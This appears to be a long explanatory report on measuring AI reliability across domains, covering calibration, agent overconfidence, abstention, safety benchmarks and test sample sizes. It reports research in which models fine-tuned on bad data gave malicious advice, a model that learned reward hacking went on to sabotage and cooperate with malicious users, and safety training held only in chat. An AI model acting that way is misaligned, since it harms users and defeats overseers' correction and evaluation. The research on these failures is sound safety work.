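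Multicalibration is the formal solution to this problem. It requires a system to be calibrated within each of a list of groups. For every group *g* on the list and every confidence level *p*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*) = *p* and *X* is in *g*) = *p*

Groups can overlap, so a question may count as both "mathematics" and "high-school level". To satisfy the requirement for its two subjects, the system above would have to report 95% in geography and 65% in law. Its answers would stay the same, but its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.1375.

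Exact multicalibration is rarely achievable, so Detommaso and colleagues define an approximate version. For each group, they take the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiply it by the group's share of all questions, and require the result to be below a chosen tolerance, α. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125 for each subject, so the system fails if α is 0.01. Weighting by share allows large errors in small groups. If law made up only 1% of questions, the same tolerance would allow any average squared gap below 1, the largest possible value, so a lawyer would still need to see the error for law itself.

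Detommaso and colleagues correct a system's confidence scores using a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong. Their algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes the most error, shifts those scores to match the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group's error is within a set tolerance.

This requires many marked answers. With 20 subjects and 10 confidence levels, there are 200 combinations, so 100 answers for each would take 20,000. Even then, an accuracy estimate near 80% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction. Real questions are spread unevenly across the combinations, and where examples are few, the algorithm may correct for chance variation. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling all answers at or below a given confidence level instead of treating each level separately.

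The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example. If medicine is one of the groups, users can trust the scores on average across medical questions, but the scores could still be much too high for dose calculations unless those are also a group.

### Differences between subjects and settings

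Real systems show differences like those in the example. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Calibration was similar in most subjects but worse in law and engineering. With one wording of the prompt, the ECE for law was 0.436, an average gap of about 44 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

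*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence. Nearly all of them were severely miscalibrated on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, but did better on MMLU-Pro, a general test. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the results don't show that the medical subject matter caused the gap. Even so, a doctor could be misled by a method's good result on a general test.

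The direction of the error can also vary. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions of four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about recalling particular words from books, but slightly underconfident about questions whose answers it could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

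Confidence can also be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check, as with the imaginary system that always reports 80%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

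*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination in 33 models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, an earlier version of MMLU-Pro. Average AUROC was 0.750 in applied and professional subjects, 0.662 in natural science and 0.655 in formal reasoning. Confidence was therefore most informative in the applied subjects, although accuracy was lowest there.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but it scored 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, in natural science. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but this was the widest spread among 33 models, and the run covered only 981 questions. For most models, Cacioli found that the pattern across subjects was unreliable. When he split the questions into two random halves, the patterns hardly correlated. Modern models make so few mistakes on MMLU that there are often only about 20 wrong answers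 per subject group to analyse. The average ranking of subjects across models is better supported than any one model's profile.

There is less evidence about reasoning settings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found Brier scores of 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. They conclude that more reasoning broadly improves calibration, but better accuracy also lowers the Brier score and could explain some of the improvement. The difference between standard and high is too small to be informative with only 200 questions.

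Results may also depend on how an evaluator asks for confidence. Twenty of Cacioli's models had also taken a different test, which asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Discrimination on that test did not correlate with discrimination on MMLU, where the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The two tests also used different questions, so the cause is unclear, but a good result on one was no evidence of a good result on the other.

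Errors in the test can look like poor calibration. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the software substituted a confidence of 50 whenever it could not read the model's own figure. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for GPT-oss-120B, whose AUROC appeared to be 0.530 but was 0.800 on its genuine responses. Mistakes in an answer key have a similar effect, because a system that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that such mistakes can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

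### Search tools and code execution

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that find information with tools that can check an answer, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA with a search tool, and mathematics problems from AIME and MATH-500 with a code interpreter. On each set, the researchers tested the model without the tool, with a prompt telling it how to use the tool, and after training it to use the tool.

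The table shows the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong under all three conditions. Ideally, these numbers would be low.

| Tool | Questions | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | NQ | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search | HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
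| Code | MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code execution made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns some text, and the model may treat text that resembles the question as support for its answer. Code is only a partial check, since a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Even with code execution, confidence in wrong answers remained above 85%.

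The two tools were used on different kinds of questions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, and clumsy use of the tool may explain some of the lost confidence. It can't explain all of it, because training raised accuracy to 77.0% and confidence in wrong answers fell further.

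Calibration can improve overall even when confidence in wrong answers rises. On NQ, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% with the trained search agent. If the model without search was about 88% confident in all its answers, as it was in the wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent's ECE was 53 points. On this rough estimate, search brought confidence closer to accuracy overall but made the remaining errors harder to notice.

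Search does not always produce severe overconfidence. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests models on difficult research questions, calibration error was 54.67% for GPT-4.1 and 9.11% for GPT-5 with the same search engine. Changing only the search engine lowered gpt-oss-120B's error from 46.48% to 40.34%, so the model seems to matter more than search quality. *BrowseComp-ZH* reports calibration errors between 39% and 65% for five commercial search products, on questions so hard that none of the products answered more than 26% correctly.

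Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to report better confidence, and found that low calibration error (ECE) can be misleading. One reward gave the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error in its confidence. At zero confidence, a right answer earned 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model had little incentive to be right unless it was also confident. On NQ, this reward cut ECE from 0.528 to 0.091 but also cut accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. A revised reward gave every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, ECE fell only to 0.303 but accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, so an evaluator comparing the two agents by ECE alone would have chosen the less accurate one.

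### Confidence in an answer and in a long task

The chance of a lapse grows with the number of steps in a task, as it does with the number of tasks. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of fifty steps right, and errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of getting them all right. The agent could be well calibrated about each step and still mislead a user who took 98% as the chance of overall success. In practice, agents repair some of their errors, and other errors cause further ones, so evaluators have to measure confidence in the whole task directly.

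*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model knows an answer from the probability that it will succeed at a task. The researchers gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after seeing the finished code. In another condition, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

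| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the predictions were much too high, and they discriminated poorly, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64. Seeing the finished code did not clearly help, perhaps because plausible-looking code is reassuring even when it is wrong. The copies could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the kind of feedback that seemed to reduce overconfidence in Xuan and colleagues' experiments. An agent that can run its own tests might do better.

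Predictions of success made during a task fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Average confidence can move towards the true success rate without helping a user identify failures. A system that predicted 35% for each of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks would have an ECE of zero, but a programmer would not know which code to check.

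The timing of a confidence statement may matter more in research tasks, where an agent can spend a long time on one line of enquiry and then abandon it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted failure substantially better after the agent's final change of direction. This is of limited use for stopping a failing task early, because an observer cannot be sure that a change of direction is the last.

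Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked 15 models to rate their confidence after completing tasks in two benchmarks. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but not on GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files. Calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks. A company could find that an agent's confidence is a useful warning in its customer-service department but not in its research department. The study used only one harness for each benchmark, so part of the difference between τ-bench and GAIA may come from the harnesses.

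### Declining to answer

A system that is unsure can also abstain, or decline to answer. Abstaining can raise accuracy without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it then declines 40 of them, including 16 it would have got right, it answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but users receive 16 fewer right answers. A report that gives only the 90% leaves out this loss, so readers also need to know that the system declined 40% of the questions.

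Evaluators differ in how they handle abstentions. In their audit of ChatGPT, Encarnación and colleagues left abstentions out of the accuracy figures and reported them separately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each one as a random guess with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving abstentions out would inflate the scores of models that decline the hardest questions. However, most of the refusals to recall words from books were about copyright, so the models were not necessarily unsure of the answer.

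When a question has no good answer, a model should abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about future events or relied on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

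With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. The gain in accuracy was much more consistent across models than the decline in abstention. More than half of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly.

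A single combined score can hide this kind of trade-off. When Xie and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of o4-mini from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The combined score changed only from 60.4% to 60.0%. These changes are very small, but much larger changes in opposite directions could also leave the combined score the same.

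## What carries over from one domain to another

Tools, memory, the user and the subject can all change how a model behaves, but some behaviour carries over from one domain to another. In the clearest examples, researchers trained a model to do one narrow task badly, and it began to behave badly on unrelated tasks.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to someone who needed money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

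The effect also occurs in domains other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, covers eight of them, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each domain, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts about other matters. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the domains produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast.

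The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so it can't simply be the result of safety training wearing off. It also appeared when the researchers trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. This method gives the model only a score for each of its own answers, so it had no bad examples to copy.

Later studies measured the rate of misaligned answers. They usually have another model score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count the answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models narrowly trained on medicine, finance and sport. On 168 prompts from outside those domains, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing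 Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate for Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

The effect does not occur in every model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. Where the effect occurs, it is hard to confine. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a comparison of training methods meant to keep the bad behaviour narrow, and none fully succeeded.

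### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. They identified features that became more active after the bad training. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

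On this explanation, a model learns from its original training text how various characters talk, including villains. A villain would give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens the villain character in every domain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports support for this in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

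The persona explanation is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues list two alternatives, one based on the intentions that the training data imply and the other on properties of the training process. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users in the training examples requested it for a security class. This result fits the first alternative, but also the persona explanation, since a helpful teacher might write the same code.

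On either account, a single change in training can affect behaviour in many domains, as one would expect if models had general traits. Such traits may not be stable, however. Training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, and Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. A general verdict that a model is trustworthy or untrustworthy may therefore no longer hold after a little more training.

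### How evenly misalignment spreads

Domingues and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment affects all bad behaviour equally. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

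For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the largest possible rise, so the shift is 0.5. The researchers left out questions from the domain of the training data so that a model trained on bad financial advice would not be penalised for giving bad financial advice.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the fine-tuning method may have reached only part of the Qwen model. Most earlier studies had reported a single rate of misalignment on a few open-ended questions. That rate correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours, so it is a good guide to the overall amount of damage. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.)

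The single rate was less useful for identifying which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of this variation.

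Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give examples of harmlessness scores after narrow training that range from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's internal activity on reading a question, measured before that training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores. The spread of misalignment therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

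Making a model more honest does not necessarily make it harmless. In the study of Llama trained on risky financial advice, the model's honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training. The researchers then adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty rose to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers to the open-ended questions were still misaligned.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

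In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to reward hack, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where it learned to reward hack. It then misbehaved in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

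The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

This result is evidence both for and against the view that trustworthiness depends on the domain. The model learned to cheat on code and then also engaged in sabotage, so the bad behaviour spread beyond the domain where the model learned it. But safety training worked only in the domain where it was applied, and an evaluator who tested the model only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had succeeded. More varied safety training reduced the problem, which suggests that good behaviour can also generalise if the training covers enough kinds of situation.

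Learning to cheat does not always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned reward hacking on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### The dispute about human character

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and correlations between different kinds of test averaged a little over 0.2. Forty years later, in *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel reviewed research on many traits and concluded that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceed about 0.3.

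The philosopher John Doris drew on such findings in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that people mostly have local traits, such as honesty in exams, and that few have a general trait of honesty. His view resembles the domain-relative view of AI and challenges Jones's suggestion that honesty, unlike competence, could be general.

One reply is that the same trait can produce different behaviour in different situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which applies personality theory to language models, attributes this view to the psychologist Gordon Allport. For example, an agreeable person may comfort a friend and compromise with a colleague. A test for identical behaviour across situations could miss such a trait.

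Seymour Epstein replied with a statistical argument in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). A single action depends on mood, chance and the details of the occasion, so it is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student's knowledge. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were much more consistent.

### Why averages predict averages

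Epstein and Doris can both be right, as a calculation shows. Suppose an evaluator tests many AI systems in *k* situations, and that scores in any two situations correlate at *r* = 0.2. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of each system's average score, which is the correlation to expect between that average and its average over another *k* situations of the same kind. For 20 situations,

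*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4/4.8 ≈ 0.83

This is high enough to rank systems fairly well. But a hospital or bank wants to know how a system will behave in its own situation. If scores in each situation have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 20 has a variance of 4.8/20 = 0.24. Its correlation with the score in one new situation is therefore

0.2/√0.24 ≈ 0.41

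| Situations tested | Correlation with the average over as many new situations | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Testing in more situations barely improves the prediction for a single use, because the correlation can never exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. If the scores are normally distributed, the system with the higher average over 20 situations will also have the higher average over another 20 about 81% of the time, but it will do better in a single new situation only about 63% of the time.

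The calculation assumes that every pair of situations is equally similar, but some tests resemble the intended use more than others. A single test that correlates at 0.5 with that use would predict it better than an average over any number of these general tests. Averaging also doesn't guarantee high reliability. Gringras estimated the reliability of an overall safety score at only 0.251, though that estimate is very uncertain.

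### Whether safety benchmarks share a common factor

If models differed in safety mainly through one general trait, a model that scored well on one safety benchmark would usually score well on the others. Capability scores show a similar pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores on 12 capability and economic benchmarks.

Safety scores are less uniform. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warn that these names only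 summarise which tests go together. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give a model credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on either of the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging all eight benchmarks hides this trade-off. It also gives extra weight to strictness, because several of the benchmarks measure it.

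In a wider study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Whether a language model had judged the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the safety concept was. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are bad, because safety itself may depend on the task, user and environment.

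Agents show a similar pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, InjecAgent tests whether it resists instructions planted in the results its tools return, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes. The median correlation between benchmark scores was 0.22, very close to the value in the worked example.

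Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the second worst on InjecAgent. It also labeled nearly every harmless record in R-Judge unsafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that such contradictions arise because refusing a user's harmful request and resisting a planted instruction draw on different abilities. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without being cautious.

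These correlations come from few models and could change. When Wang, Han and colleagues had tested only seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

The lack of a single safety factor is compatible with the experiments on emergent misalignment. Those experiments compare a model before and after deliberately harmful training, while the benchmark studies mostly compare released models, whose developers have usually trained them to behave well. If the benchmark studies included models with the toxic persona, a strong general factor might appear, just as general health would explain more of the variation in athletic performance if some of the athletes had pneumonia.

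### Whether the common part is only capability

The part that safety scores share may simply be general capability, because a more capable model understands more questions. This seems true of some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, perhaps because a model can get BBQ questions wrong by misreading them as well as through bias. Some of the loss Gringras measured on BBQ may therefore reflect poorer reasoning.

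But more capable models are not always safer. Desai and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse on benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and found that it correlated at +0.60 with success in simulated customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 on the original set of models and −0.16 on a larger one. Models of similar capability from different developers also differed in safety.

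Some agreement between tests remains after controlling for capability. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of a trait that extends across several tests but is much narrower than safety in general.

### One release decision for many uses

Another practical argument for general assessment is that a developer usually decides once whether to release a model, and cannot first test every use customers will find for it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety scores already influence release decisions. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because after release anyone can fine-tune them or put them in a new harness, and the developer cannot take them back.

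However, a developer can decide whether to release a model without giving it a single overall score, by setting a minimum standard for each kind of behaviour and withholding the model if it fails any of them. Similarly, a car must pass separate checks of its brakes, lights and tyres before it is allowed on the road, and excellent lights do not make up for bad brakes. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, recommend reporting five properties of an agent separately, including robustness and respect for permissions. They would combine the five into one number only for a deployment whose priorities are known.

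An overall number also depends on assumptions about how people will use the model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed to refuse the second kind about twice as often. Requests involving hate or toxicity are also more common, so their estimated exposure was roughly 7 per 100,000 queries, compared with 1 for self-harm. These figures would differ for a service with different users, and they don't account for how serious each harm is.

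General tests are probably most useful for finding reasons not to release a model. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model that gives malicious answers to ordinary questions may also misbehave in many other uses, so a developer would be right to hold it back without testing each one. A good general result is weaker evidence about other uses. The Anthropic model behaved well in chat but not as an agent, and models trained on insecure code became more discriminatory despite a misalignment rate of 0.00. A hospital considering a model with good general scores still needs to test it on the hospital's own work.

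## When a test result supports a claim about deployment

Even if a hospital tests an AI system on its own work, it still has to infer how the system will behave later. The test covers a sample of past cases, and the hospital's decision concerns patients who have not arrived yet. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions for this inference:

- The test has enough cases to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one.
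- The test inputs represent the inputs that the system will receive in use.
- Passing reflects a property that extends beyond the test, and not just a learned ability to pass it.

Kaur writes about red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but the conditions apply to any behavioural evaluation. Meeting one of them does not make up for missing another. Testing a system on a million English prompts provides little evidence of how it answers in Hindi. A system that recognises when it is being tested could pass a large, representative test and then behave differently in use.

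### How many cases a test needs

The 3/*n* rule for clean results, used earlier, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system gets through 300 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The clean result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. A service could pass this test and still fail on about 500 of the 50,000 questions it answers each year.

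The table, from Kaur's calculations, shows how often a system would pass without a single failure, for different true failure rates and test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
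| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur compared eight widely used evaluation suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts, with this standard. Seven are big enough that a system with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. None is big enough to do the same for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 prompts. Comparing two models is harder still, since reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time.

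These findings concern only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and the suites don't all measure harmful output. In XSTest, for example, Kaur counted only the 250 harmless prompts.

The rarer a harm is, the less a clean result on a test of fixed size should change an evaluator's mind about how often the harm occurs. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

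Besides adding prompts, evaluators can use a test that better separates unsafe models from safe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so a probability of 50% becomes 10%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration. Evaluators would have to measure the real rates by trying the same attack on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories often have a suitable unsafe model but almost never publish the result.

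The calculations also assume independent cases. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The 1% bound then rises to roughly 1.9%.

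### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

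Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because running the test again would give the same result. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because another 100 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder, and the usual 95% interval for it runs from about 72% to 88%. The same reasoning applies to a failure rate on a safety benchmark.

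Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 models and three common benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company choosing between two such models would have good evidence that one did better on the test, but not that it would do better on new questions of the same type.

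The statistical method that Keller and colleagues recommend also separates two reasons for a middling score, uneven performance across questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, but they were more consistent when they answered the same one repeatedly. More of the variation on the arguments came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so asking again is more likely to expose an error about an argument than one about a table.

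Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. A model's accuracy on a thousand more medical exam questions of the same style would not show how accurate it is with patients who leave out symptoms or misspell a drug's name.

### The mix of uses

If evaluators know the failure rate for each kind of use, they can estimate the rate in deployment. Let *s*ₖ be the share of use that is of kind *k*, and *r*ₖ the failure rate for that kind. Then

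deployment failure rate = Σ *s*ₖ*r*ₖ

Consider a customer-service assistant that fails on 1% of routine questions and 8% of complaints. If 80% of its work is routine, it fails 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4% of the time. If 80% of its work is complaints, it fails 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.6% of the time. Nothing about the assistant has changed. The mix can also determine which of two systems is better:

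| | Routine questions | Complaints | 80% routine | 80% complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 8% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| System B | 3% | 4% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

Failure rates on a test's mix of prompts can differ greatly from those in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's responses were unsafe on harassment prompts built around earlier models' failures. On conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns might violate its harassment policy, before any other safeguards. The first figure is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but it is about 300 times too high as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

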